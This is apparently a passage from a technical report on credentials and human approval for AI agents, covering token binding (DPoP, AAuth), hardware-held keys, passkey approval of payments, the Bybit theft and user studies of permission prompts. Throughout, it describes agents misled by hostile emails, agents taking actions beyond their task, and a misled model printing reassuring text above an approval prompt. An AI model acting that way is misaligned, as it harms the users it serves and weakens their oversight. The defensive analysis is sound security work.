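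The service makes the final decision and may give fewer permissions than the grant lists. Atlassian, which makes project-tracking software, says it still issues its own scoped tokens after checking the identity provider's grant.

The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* lists the problems this solves. Security staff could not enforce a single policy when each employee approved connections separately, and when someone left, the company had to cut off access at every service. The 2026 launch announcement adds that removing the step where employees choose an account makes it harder to connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

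Support was limited at launch. Okta was the only identity provider, and the agent applications were Anthropic's Claude products and the code editor Visual Studio Code. Among services, Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase supported it, though Atlassian described its version as a private beta. The draft recommends the method only for applications that can keep their own secret, so it does not suit an assistant that runs entirely on Ana's laptop.

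This broker also hands out tokens instead of making the calls itself. The application therefore holds an ordinary bearer token unless the company ties the tokens to a key. The draft lets the application send an actor token but does not define how the identity provider should check it or whether the grant should contain an `act` field to identify the agent. Parecki and colleagues warn that an application might otherwise pair a valid user token with an unrelated actor token and overstate that actor's authority.

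Convenient setup may also widen an agent's access. In *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, Anthropic says that users inherit access through their existing groups and roles, and that a connection is ready the first time someone opens Claude. An employee who would have connected only her calendar may now have an agent that can also reach the design files and the database. A hostile email could then trick the agent into using tools she never chose to connect. Administrators can limit this by approving few services for each group, and a grant can carry narrow scopes or structured permissions.

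### Revocation and the delay that remains

How quickly a cancelled token stops working depends on how the service checks it. Some services check the token with the authorization server on every request, so cancellation takes effect on the next call. This adds an extra exchange of messages to each request, and the service cannot work if the authorization server is down. Other services check the signature and expiry time on a token like Ana's themselves, which is faster, but they accept a cancelled token until it expires. Cancelling Ana's refresh token prevents new access tokens but leaves the current one working.

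Token exchange adds tokens to track. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old and new tokens. When an authorization server cancels a token, it may also cancel the tokens obtained from it, but the standard does not require this. If Ana cancels the assistant's original token, a token that the invoice-reading service got by exchange may still work.

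The Model Context Protocol guide to the enterprise extension says that revocation at the identity provider takes effect immediately across all MCP clients. That is true of new grants, but not necessarily of access tokens that services have already issued. In the examples in Parecki and colleagues' draft, a grant lasts 1,000 seconds and an access token lasts 86,400. Suppose an administrator cuts Ana off just after the identity provider has issued a grant. Her application could redeem it 1,000 seconds later for a token that lasts another day, so her agent could keep working for about 24 hours and 17 minutes. With 15-minute access tokens, it would have to stop after about 32 minutes. These lifetimes are only examples, and each service chooses its own. The draft advises services not to issue refresh tokens in this arrangement, so the application has to keep returning to the identity provider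 for new grants.

Providers can shorten the delay by notifying one another. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework gives them a standard format for this. When the identity provider ends Ana's session, it sends a signed message to each subscribed service, which can then cancel her tokens before they expire. Even services that check tokens themselves can do this if they keep a list of cancelled sessions and consult it on each call.

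Some delay still remains. The message takes time to arrive, and the service then has to match the person in it to an account and find every token it has issued for her. Services that have not subscribed never receive the message. The longest delay usually comes before any message is sent, because somebody first has to notice the theft. At Salesloft Drift, twelve days passed between the first known theft and the mass revocation, long enough for over a million calls at one per second. Cancelling a token also does not reverse a completed payment or restore a server the thief has deleted.

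## What does locking a credential to a device prevent?

Short lifetimes and narrow permissions reduce what a thief can do with a copied token, but the copy still works. A service can instead tie the token to a cryptographic key and refuse any request not also signed with that key. If the key sits in hardware that never releases it, the thief can't use the token on their own computer.

### A key that signs but cannot be copied out

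Many computers contain a component built to hold keys. Windows machines usually have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is a security chip or an equivalent part of the main processor. Recent Apple devices have the Secure Enclave, a separate processor. When a program asks for a new key, the component creates a public and private key internally and returns only the public one. The program can then send it data, which it signs without evaluating. No command reads out the private key, so malware that copies every file on the disk doesn't get it.

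An agent that runs in the cloud can use an enclave, a part of a server that the processor isolates from the other software on the machine. The enclave can protect the agent's code as well as its key.

Shipped software does not always use this hardware, even when its designers meant it to. Microsoft's *ADR-003* (2026) is the decision record of a project that runs agents on developers' own machines. The project replaced a secret in a plain settings file with a private key that signs the agent's sign-in requests. The April text stated that the key would never leave secure hardware, but according to a later amendment, the Mac and Linux versions keep it in the operating system's credential store, in a form that software can export. On Windows, the software puts the key in the TPM if it can, and otherwise uses software storage tied to the user's Windows profile. Only the key in the TPM is strictly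 device-bound.

### DPoP, step by step

OAuth has a standard for tying tokens to keys, called DPoP, which Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define. It does not require secure hardware, but a key that software can copy gives much weaker protection. With DPoP, Ana's assistant would pay her supplier like this:

1. The runtime creates a key pair.
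2. When the runtime asks the bank's authorization server for a token, it attaches a proof. The proof is a short text that contains the public key and carries a signature made with the private key.
3. The authorization server checks the proof and issues an access token that contains the key's thumbprint, a hash of the public key. (A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes.)
4. For every call to the payments service, the runtime signs a new proof and sends it with the token.
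5. The service checks the token, then the proof, then whether the two belong together.

The access token has the same fields as an ordinary one, plus an entry such as `"cnf": {"jkt": "..."}` for the thumbprint. The main part of the proof for the payment could look like this:

```json
{
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://bank.example/payments",
  "iat": 1796115700,
  "jti": "k3Vq81xTz0aBm7Rw",
  "ath": "hash-of-the-access-token"
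}
```

The proof contains the request's method and address, the time of signing, a unique number and a hash of the access token. The hash prevents anyone from using the proof with a different token.

Fett and colleagues list twelve checks for the server. The request must carry exactly one proof, of the right type, signed with an acceptable algorithm. The server also verifies the signature, checks that the method and address in the proof match the request, and rejects proofs that are too old. Finally, it hashes the public key in the proof and compares the result with the thumbprint in the token. Without that comparison, a thief could use a stolen token by creating a new key pair and signing a valid proof with it. Because the thief's key has a different thumbprint, the comparison fails and the server refuses the request.

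DPoP also protects refresh tokens issued to public clients, such as most software on a laptop, by requiring the authorization server to tie them to the key. A thief who copies only the refresh token from Ana's laptop cannot use it elsewhere to get new access tokens. The standard does not tie refresh tokens to the key for programs that log in with their own credentials, because it relies on that login to protect them.

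### What a DPoP proof leaves unsigned

The proof covers the request's method and address but not its body, which in a payment holds the amount and the payee. If someone changes 240 euros to 24,000 in the body, the proof is still valid. The proof also leaves out anything after a question mark in the address, where many services put search terms or record numbers. Fett and colleagues left these parts out because programs format the same web request in slightly different ways, and a signature over all of it would often fail for harmless reasons.

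Encryption between the runtime and the bank normally stops outsiders from changing a request's body. But an attacker who can read the request, for example through a compromised proxy, can copy the token and proof and send them to the same address with a new body. Servers limit this by accepting each proof only for seconds or minutes, and they can also reject a proof whose unique number they have already seen. The second check requires a shared record of recent numbers, which a large service with many separate servers may not have.

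A program that controls the key can also sign proofs in advance. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who creates proofs with future dates on a work computer, then uses them on another machine to get around the bank's audit controls. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the service supplied. Without such values, the hash of the access token in each proof still limits the damage, because nobody can prepare a proof for a token that has not been issued yet.

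### Signing the body as well

HTTP Message Signatures, a more general standard, lets a program choose which parts of a web request to sign. To include the body, the program puts a hash of it in a header and signs that header. If someone then changes an amount in the body, its hash no longer matches the signed one, and the service rejects the request.

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), a draft still in progress, builds on this standard. It gives each agent its own name and signing key. The agent's provider issues a token containing the agent's public key, and the agent signs every request. A service can recognize an agent it has never dealt with before, so the developer does not have to register the agent at each service or copy API keys around.

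AAuth can cover more than DPoP, but by default it covers about the same:

| Part of the request | DPoP proof | AAuth signature |
|---|---|---|
| Method, host and path | Yes | Yes |
| Text after a question mark | No | Only if the service requires it |
| Body | No | Only if the service requires it |
| Time of signing | Yes | Yes |
| Unique number | Yes | No |

The September draft requires the body hash at the servers that grant permissions, because the content of those requests decides what the agent may do. At ordinary services, the hash is required only if the service asks for it. Hardt explains that these services handle many kinds of traffic, including streamed uploads, for which computing a hash beforehand is awkward. A bank that adopted AAuth without requiring the body hash would leave the amount unsigned, as DPoP does.

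AAuth guards against resent requests mainly by having the server reject signatures more than 60 seconds old, unless the server has set another limit. The server may also keep a list of recent requests and refuse duplicates. However, the suggested list identifies a request by key, second, method, host and path, so two legitimate payments sent in the same second would look like duplicates.

The key that signs AAuth requests does not have to be stored in hardware. *AAuth Bootstrap* (Hardt, 2026) describes an arrangement for phones in which a long-lived hardware key vouches for a short-lived key that signs the web requests. The phone can renew the short-lived key by itself, and the provider's tokens last at most 24 hours. Malware that copied the short-lived key and its token from memory could therefore act from another machine for up to a day. By May, Hardt had turned this material into informational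 advice in *AAuth Bootstrap Guidance* (2026), so an agent provider can follow the pattern or choose another. For services that already use OAuth, Hardt recommends DPoP.

With both DPoP and AAuth, software signs the requests, so the runtime can sign thousands an hour without Ana touching the laptop.

### How a passkey chooses its website

Passkeys also use keys that a device holds, and they add protection against fake websites. Each passkey belongs to one site. When Ana signs in to her bank, the bank sends a random challenge, and her device signs it together with data that identifies the site. Her browser takes the site's address from its open connection. If she follows a link to a convincing copy of the bank at another address, the browser looks for a passkey for that address and finds none, so the forger gets no usable sign-in even if Ana is fooled.

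This property could help an agent, since a hostile email may direct it to a false address as easily as it would a person. But a passkey requires a person's gesture at each use, and Ganesan adds that software cannot enrol one on its own. An agent that works alone therefore needs a key it can use without a gesture, and something other than the model has to supply the address.

### The Agent Authenticator

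Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, a design from November 2026, is meant to provide both. It treats the model and every program the model starts as untrusted. Only the authenticator, a separate signing process that runs with its own privileges, can use the keys.

The runtime reads the destination address from the live encrypted connection and passes it to the authenticator. The model can request a payment, but it cannot set the address that goes into the signature. If an email leads the model to contact a fake bank, the authenticator has no key for that address, so it cannot sign.

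Each agent has a separate key for each service. To register Ana's assistant at her bank:

1. The runtime asks the bank for a registration, and the bank replies with a one-time number.
2. The authenticator creates a key for this agent and this bank. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement about the hardware that holds the key, which includes the bank's number.
3. The authenticator shows Ana a plain-language draft of what the agent may do, and she signs this mandate with her passkey.
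4. The bank checks the attestation, the mandate and her signature, then stores the new public key under her account. She can cancel it without affecting her own sign-in.

When the agent requests an action, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs a record of the request. The record includes the bank's address, a fresh challenge from the bank, the action, a hash of the mandate and a counter. One flag indicates that the agent is acting within its mandate. Another indicates that a person approved this particular action. If that second flag is set, Ana's own passkey signature must accompany the record.

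The counter must rise with each signature. If the bank receives a number that is not higher than the last, it assumes somebody has cloned the key and revokes it. Two requests that a legitimate agent makes at nearly the same moment might arrive in the wrong order and trigger a revocation, so a working version would need to handle that case.

After checking the signed record, which specifies the action, the bank issues a short-lived access token tied to the agent's key through DPoP. The DPoP proofs sent with later calls do not cover the request body, so the token has to carry the amount and payee as structured permissions, and the bank has to enforce them.

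#### Assurance levels

Hardware makers describe their key storage in different formats. The authenticator translates their statements into four levels so that a service need not understand each one:

| Level | Where the key is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Ordinary software | A key file on disk |
| AL1 | A system key store without hardware isolation, or only a cloud platform's identity for the program | A software key store |
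| AL2 | Dedicated secure hardware, with the rest of the computer's software not isolated | A TPM or Secure Enclave |
| AL3 | An isolated environment that also protects the agent's code | A cloud enclave |

A package registry could then require AL2 and a person's approval before an agent publishes anything. The levels rank how well the hardware protects the key and, at AL3, the code. Even AL3 doesn't assure a service of what prompted a request, because a well-protected agent can still read a hostile email. The scheme also depends on the hardware makers' signing keys. Ganesan notes that detailed hardware statements can let services recognize the same device in different places, a problem that sending only the level reduces but doesn't remove.

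#### Records

The authenticator records each request it signs or refuses, including the agent, the person who gave the mandate, the action, the target and the outcome. Each record contains a hash of the one before it, so altering an old record changes every later hash. Each signed request also carries the latest hash, so the services Ana uses hold hashes that she or an investigator can check against the full log. The authenticator also sends a signed signal at regular intervals, so a missing signal can reveal that someone has switched it off.

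These records would show whether Ana or her assistant deleted a file at a service. They provide less assurance about files the agent edits on Ana's own machine, because those edits involve no credential. The runtime reports those edits, and the log marks those entries as coming from the runtime.

#### What supports the design

Nobody has built a full Agent Authenticator. Ganesan offers an informal security argument and plans to check the protocol with formal tools. The paper has no measurements of speed, ease of use or cost. Ganesan also assumes that the attacker has no administrator rights on the laptop.

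In Ganesan's estimates of how the design would have fared in five incidents, hardware provides only part of the protection. For the 2025 GitHub case, Ganesan proposes a mandate that names the repositories the agent may use. Against the Shai-Hulud worm, Ganesan relies on non-copyable keys and on a person approving each publication. Without that approval, a worm on a developer's machine might still be able to publish from there. The Nx theft is the clearest case for hardware, because the script collected credentials from disk and would have found none to copy if developers had moved them all into the authenticator.

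### 1Password's local anchor

In July 2026, the password manager company 1Password proposed a related design in *Delegated authority, running locally* (Culea, 2026). The design uses an application the user has already installed, such as the password manager, as the local anchor. The anchor keeps a private key in the Secure Enclave or TPM and registers the matching public key with the authorization server once. A company can vouch for a laptop it manages, but on a personal computer registration relies on the user's signed-in session, so the server should give the agent fewer permissions and ask for confirmation more often.

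Each time an agent requests a credential, the anchor checks the requesting program's code signature. Mac and Windows can use this signature to check who published the program and whether it has changed since it was signed. If the signature belongs to the expected publisher, the anchor issues a signed credential that names the agent and lasts ten minutes or less. The runtime sends this credential and a token representing the user to the authorization server. The server returns an access token that names both the agent and the user, but it doesn't issue refresh tokens to local agents.

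Ganesan's authenticator has a key for each service, and the agent's access tokens work only with that key. In Culea's design, the anchor's key signs the agent's credential, but the resulting access token is a bearer token. Culea would limit the loss from a stolen access token by having it expire after about 15 minutes. Each call would also need a second token, valid for about a minute and tied to a declared purpose and tool.

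Parts of Culea's design are in use. In 1Password for Claude, the application checks the code signature of the program that connects to it. The user approves each request, and the agent works through a short-lived grant without seeing sensitive values. 1Password has not yet shipped standard agent names, token exchange, purpose-bound tokens or rapid revocation. Culea calls the full design aspirational and doesn't claim that anyone has built all of it.

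### A copied token, hostile software and a misled agent

Hardware binding works best against copying. If the stolen Salesloft Drift tokens had required a key locked inside Drift's servers, the thieves could not have used them through Tor or from rented machines. They would have had to send their requests from inside Drift's systems, and only for as long as they had access there. Ganesan's design gives this protection to each service key. Under Culea's design, a thief can still use a copied access token for some minutes, and Culea acknowledges that another program under the same user account can read tokens from memory.

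Hostile software on Ana's laptop can also use the key to sign while the key stays in the chip. Fett and colleagues warn that an attacker who can run code inside the application can keep obtaining valid proofs while the application is online, and can send them to a different machine and use them there. The attacker may also be able to start a new authorization without the user noticing and tie the resulting tokens to their own key, so that those tokens keep working after Ana closes her laptop.

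So the signing component has to decide which programs it will serve. Ganesan's authenticator accepts only processes that it launched, which it recognizes from their ancestry and, where possible, their code signatures. 1Password's anchor relies on code signatures. The Nx attackers' script started AI agents already installed on the victim's computer. Such an agent would have a genuine signature, but an ancestry check would show that the authenticator had not launched it. Signatures are also less informative for agents that run as scripts, since the signed program may be a general-purpose interpreter such as Python. Ancestry is less helpful when a coding agent installs a poisoned package, because the package's script is then a descendant of the agent. The authenticator would have to distinguish the agent's runtime from the programs that the runtime starts.

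These are software checks. Ganesan points out that most desktop systems cannot prove to the hardware which process requested a signature, and that an attacker with administrator rights can defeat the ancestry check. Culea likewise says that code signing reduces this weakness on ordinary laptops but does not eliminate it. For actions that matter, Ganesan relies instead on a new approval from a person, which hostile software cannot forge.

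Locking a credential to a device doesn't stop a misled agent, because the agent still passes every check. When Ana's assistant pays a forged invoice, the right runtime connects to the right bank, the key is in the TPM, and the signature covers the exact amount and payee. If the agent in the 2025 GitHub case had used DPoP, it would have attached a valid proof to each request for a private repository.

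Binding a key to a single website stops the agent from sending its credentials to an attacker's site. It has no effect when the attacker wants the agent to misuse a service it is allowed to use. The outcome then depends on the limits on what the agent may do.

Culea's purpose-bound tokens are meant to address this case. In the example, a coding assistant is allowed to open a pull request, and a hostile text contains an instruction to delete a branch as well. The server refuses the deletion because it has issued no token for it. But in Culea's sequence, the local agent itself records the stated purpose and requests the token. If hostile text can change that purpose first, protection depends on the server's policy and the narrow access token, which covers only pull requests on one repository. Culea also says that the token proves what somebody declared, which may differ from what the user wanted.

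### Lost devices and the cost of adoption

A key that nobody can copy cannot be backed up. If Ana's laptop breaks, the assistant's keys are lost, and she has to register a new device at each service or with a provider that vouches for the agent. In the scheme Hardt drafted for phones, reinstalling the application can have the same effect, because the new installation has a new key that the provider does not recognize. The user must then sign in and consent again.

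Hardt's arrangement lets one agent identity have keys on several devices, so Ana's phone could keep working if her laptop fails. If she thinks an attacker has control, she can cancel the identity at the provider and cut off every device at once. Recovery has to be as strict as first registration, because an attacker who can sign in as Ana and register a new device gets a legitimate key without extracting the old one.

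A cloud agent can avoid part of this problem by using disposable keys. Ganesan proposes that the agent's credentials last for one task, and that its enclave receive keys only after proving that it runs the expected software. When a job moves from a laptop to the cloud, the cloud agent gets a new key and a mandate no broader than the old one.

Services also have to implement DPoP. One that hasn't will probably ignore the thumbprint and accept a DPoP token as an ordinary bearer token, so a thief can use a copy there. Fett and colleagues require services that support both kinds of token to refuse this downgrade. As a partial step, they allow an authorization server to issue ordinary access tokens and tie only the refresh token to a key. Services then need no changes, and a thief on another computer can use a stolen access token only for its short life.

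The agent's runtime also has to change so that it signs a new proof for every request, including retries after a network error, and handles the fresh values some servers require. In Microsoft's project, every device needs its own certificate, and the first registration needs an administrator or an automated process. The team noted that its self-signed certificates had no revocation system, which it accepted for a trial.

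The Agent Authenticator's supporters would also have to persuade services to check mandates and assurance levels. For services that support neither, Ganesan would let the authenticator act as a credential broker and would record its actions at AL1 or lower, even if the laptop has a TPM.

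## What does a person's signature on one action prove?

A key locked inside Ana's laptop will sign any payment her agent requests, even one suggested by a hostile email. Her bank can add a check that the agent can't pass alone by holding the payment until Ana approves it with her own key. Passkeys suit this job because they require a gesture from the user. *AI Agents Authentication* (Delitz, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of gesture. User presence is a tap or click, which shows that somebody is at the device. User verification is a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, which shows that the device recognizes the person. A website can require user verification, and the signed data includes a flag for each kind.

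### Ana approves 240 euros

When Ana signs in to her bank, the challenge is random, so her signature shows that she was present but nothing about what she wanted. To get her approval for one payment, the bank can derive the challenge from the payment:

1. The assistant's runtime asks the bank to pay the supplier 240 euros. The bank holds the payment and writes it out in a fixed form, adding a one-time number and an expiry time.
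2. The bank sends this text to its app on Ana's phone.
3. The app shows her a summary of the text, with the amount, the supplier's name and the account number.
4. The app computes the text's hash and gives it to the phone as the passkey challenge.
5. Ana touches the fingerprint reader. The phone signs the hash together with the bank's identity, the gesture flags and a counter.
6. The bank computes the hash of the payment it is about to make and compares it with the hash Ana signed. If they match and the signature is valid, it pays.

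The text in step 1 could look like this:

```json
{
  "action": "payment",
  "bank": "bank.example",
  "payee_name": "Supplier Ltd",
  "payee_account": "supplier-account-0123",
  "amount": "240.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "request_number": "p7Kd02Xw",
  "valid_until": 1796116000
}
```

The form has to be exact because "240" and "240.00" have different hashes, so the bank must fix the order of the fields and how to write amounts and dates. It must also include every field that matters, since an attacker could change a missing one without affecting the hash. There is no common format yet. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, describes its work on "verifiable user instructions" for agents in *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, but the standards are still in development.

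Suppose an attacker gets hold of Ana's signed approval and tries to use it for something else:

| What the attacker sends | Why the bank refuses it |
|---|---|
| 240 euros to a different account | The payment's hash differs from the one Ana signed |
| 24,000 euros to the supplier | The payment's hash differs from the one Ana signed |
| The original payment a second time | The bank has already used that request number |
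| The original payment for the first time, an hour later | The approval has expired |

With a standard hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second payment with the same hash. Mistakes in the bank's software are a more likely problem. If the bank checked the signature against a copy of the text sent by the runtime but paid according to a separate instruction, the check would succeed and the money could go to any account. The bank also has to mark the request number as used in the same step as the payment. Otherwise, two copies of the request that reach two of its servers at once might both go through. If the connection fails after the bank has paid, the runtime may legitimately resend the request, and the bank should return the first result without paying again.

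Ganesan's Agent Authenticator uses the same idea for actions that need a person's approval. Ana's passkey signs a hash of the record that the agent's key has signed, so her approval covers that one action and the bank can tell what each key signed.

### Signing in again, or signing the payment

If Ana had to approve every action, she would have little reason to use an assistant. With step-up approval, a service requires fresh approval only for sensitive actions. In a working prototype by the developer embesozzi, a separate policy program checks what Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is trying to do. If the policy requires approval, the work pauses until the user responds with a passkey. Something outside the agent has to decide when to ask, because an agent misled by a hostile email may not ask.

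Some step-up designs have the user sign in again without signing the action. Delitz recommends a fresh passkey sign-in before an agent deletes a repository or transfers funds. The agent then receives a narrow token with the extra permission. The passkey signature covers a random challenge, and the token's limits determine what the agent can do next. If the token permits any payment for 15 minutes, Ana has in effect approved every payment the agent makes in that time. A token that contains the amount and payee avoids this, provided the authorization server showed her those details.

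### What the bank knows afterwards

| Question about the payment | Does a valid signature settle it? |
|---|---|
| Did Ana's passkey sign? | Yes |
| Did a person give a fingerprint or PIN? | Yes, if the bank requires user verification and checks the flag |
| Do the amount and account match the signed text? | Yes |
| Is this the first use of the approval? | Yes, if the bank records used request numbers |
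| Did Ana's screen show the same payment? | No |
| Did she read it? | No |
| Does the account belong to the supplier? | No |
| Was it wise to pay? | No |

A signature proves that Ana's key was used, but not necessarily that Ana used it. Many passkeys sync between a person's devices through an online account, so someone who takes over that account may be able to sign. Ganesan recommends device-bound passkeys for approvers. A relative who knows Ana's PIN can also produce a signature that the bank can't distinguish from hers.

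### The screen that shows the action

The phone's own passkey prompt typically names the website but not the amount, so Ana has to rely on another program's summary, shown beforehand, to match the real payment.

In embesozzi's prototype, the approval prompt appears in the terminal, the text window where Claude Code also runs. A script attached to Claude Code takes the challenge out of an incoming message and passes it to the passkey. This is convenient because the user doesn't have to copy codes or open a browser window. embesozzi describes the result as cryptographic proof of human intent for that exact operation, but hostile software that controlled the terminal could print a harmless description and pass on the challenge for another action, and the signature would still be valid. Even without hostile software, a misled model could do some of the same damage by printing a reassuring explanation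 just above the prompt.

A trusted display is a screen that the agent and its runtime can't write to. The program behind it should build the summary from the same text that it hashes, so that the two match. The bank's app on Ana's phone is a trusted display if the agent runs on her laptop. An attacker would then need to compromise the phone or the bank as well.

Ganesan's design sends a summary of the action to the approver's own device, and the procedure is the same whether the agent runs on a laptop or in the cloud. If the agent runs on a laptop, the authenticator that sends the summary runs there too, so an attacker with administrator rights on the laptop might be able to send a false summary. Ganesan's threat model excludes such attackers. The design would be safer if the approver's device received the full record and computed both the summary and the hash itself.

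A summary can also be accurate but leave out something important, as when "Delete server 17" describes a request that also deletes the server's backups. The service has direct access to its own defaults, so it can list such consequences more reliably than the agent can.

### Bybit: valid signatures on the wrong transaction

In February 2025, thieves stole cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit by changing what its authorized signers saw. No AI agent was involved, but the signers were approving single actions with their own keys, as Ana does. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) dates the theft to about 21 February and attributes it to North Korea. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, written for the security firm NCC Group, value the loss at more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether, the currency of the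 Ethereum network.

Bybit kept the money in a wallet that released funds only after at least three authorized people had signed. They managed the wallet through a web page run by Safe, a wallet provider. In a statement that the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) published a week after the theft, Safe's team traced the attack to a Safe developer's compromised computer. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports interim findings from Sygnia, a forensics company that Bybit hired. Sygnia found that the signers' browsers had loaded altered code from Safe's cloud storage, and it had found no break-in to Bybit's own systems.

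In Rivas and colleagues' reconstruction, the altered page worked normally for most users, but when one of Bybit's signers approved a transfer, it swapped in a different transaction just before the signing step and put the original details back afterwards. The replacement transaction put the wallet under the control of the attackers' own program, and they then emptied it. The wallet had checked the signatures before making the change, and they were valid for the transaction it received.

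The signers probably had a chance to notice. Many people who hold large sums keep their keys on a hardware wallet, a small device with its own screen. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, an expert says the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on that device. But those details would have been hard to read. According to Rivas and colleagues, some devices can't display this kind of message at all, so the owner has to sign without seeing what it contains. Others list its fields but show the instruction inside as a string of code. One field did show an unusual type of operation, but Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of that type in January.

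Bybit stressed in its release that the attacker had deceived the signers, while Rivas and colleagues also fault the signers for trusting the web page. Safe reported that outside researchers had found no vulnerabilities in its wallet contracts or source code. But Rivas and colleagues infer that Safe's server accepted a transaction whose signature didn't match it, and they found that Safe had since added a check for this.

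Requiring several signers didn't help because they all relied on the same web page. Likewise, if Ana and a colleague both had to approve large payments but read summaries from the agent's runtime, the second approval would add little protection. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet limited to plain transfers, which a small screen can describe in words. They also suggest an independent service that checks each transaction against preset rules. It could have refused the unusual operation no matter what anyone had seen or signed.

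### The European rule on amount and payee

European payment law already requires something close to Ana's signed approval. Strong customer authentication is a check that uses at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a PIN and possession of a phone. For remote electronic payments, the bank must also tie the approval to the payment, which the law calls dynamic linking. Under Article 5, in *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a payment provider must ensure four things:

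- The payer knows the amount and the payee.
- The approval code is specific to that amount and that payee.
- The code the provider accepts corresponds to the original amount and to the payee the payer agreed to.
- Any change to either one invalidates the code.

The law does not require a particular technology. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) list digital signatures and one-time passwords among the acceptable methods, so a passkey signature over the payment's hash could serve as the code.

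Article 5 also requires providers to protect the authenticity and integrity of the information they display to the payer, from the creation of the authentication code to its use. A bank that let an agent's runtime write the summary the payer sees would have trouble showing that it had met this requirement.

The rule is looser than Ana's signed text in two respects. First, some older code-generating devices accept only digits, so a customer can't type in the letters of an international account number. The European Banking Authority's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* therefore allows a code computed from part of the account number, or from none of it, as long as the four requirements hold. Second, when a payer approves a batch of payments together, the code only has to be specific to the total and the payees. On that wording, a code for 240 euros to one supplier and 760 to another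 might still be valid if somebody swapped the two amounts, whereas a hash of the whole list would change.

A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of the current law. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expect that banks will have to comply in the first half of 2028. Merchants can already collect some payments, such as subscriptions, without a new approval each time, because they start these payments under an earlier agreement. Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, argues that under the Council's position on the new regulation, a purchase an agent makes at the customer's request doesn't qualify for this treatment. It would therefore still need strong authentication, unless another exemption applied.

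### How people respond to repeated prompts

All of this assumes that Ana reads what she signs. Long before agents existed, researchers doubted that people read such prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies which found that Android users paid little attention to permission requests and often misunderstood them, and that people notice a repeated security warning less and less.

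Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most of the requests were probably harmless and right to approve, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which the right answer was clear. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, it replaced one ordinary prompt with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, a model that checks each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier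 missed.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been more careless than they would be at home. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval with the classifier as the default. Still, the catch rate was so low that people could do much better with their own files and still miss most dangerous requests.

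People give a more flattering account of themselves. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These are self-reports from a different group of people, so the gap between 47.7% and 13.6% is only suggestive.

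### Fewer prompts, for actions nobody can undo

The usual reply is to ask for approval only when a mistake would be permanent. Suppose Ana's assistant files 60 messages, pays two invoices and deletes one server in a day. Asking every time would mean 63 prompts, while asking only about the payments and the deletion would mean three. Filing needs no prompt because she can move a misfiled message back later.

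Some evidence supports this. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests, so the same people push back more when the question is bigger and comes less often. They may reject plans because they prefer another approach, though, and not because they see a danger. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who use coding agents, recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some outright. It also recommends ways to undo an agent's changes, so that people don't have to catch every problem beforehand. It presents the idea that people review less closely as requests pile up as a hypothesis for later work.

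The most direct test, Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave a discouraging result. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and prompted them about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. The third group set rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. These rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9.

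The table gives the share of people who said yes when asked about an action outside the task:

| Action outside the task | Asked about everything | Asked when the model chose | Asked under their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport about the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
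| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Showing people fewer prompts did not lead to more refusals. Participants who decided on every action themselves stopped 59.6% of the unwanted ones, while those who set their own rules stopped about 40%, including the actions their "never" rules blocked automatically. The second group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so most decisions still depended on prompts. Participants in that group saw a prompt only if they had not already ruled the action out, so they may have been more inclined to agree. Some later recruits were also all placed in that group, so the comparison isn't fully random.

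Yan's results don't look much like the effect of fatigue. Participants faced only 18 prompts, not hundreds, and spent about eight seconds on each decision. The agent's extra actions were often plausibly helpful, and someone planning a trip may well be happy for it to call the airport. But more than a third of those asked also approved a permanent deletion they had not requested. If prompts had been limited to irreversible actions, these people would still have been asked about the deletion, and the limit would not have made them refuse.

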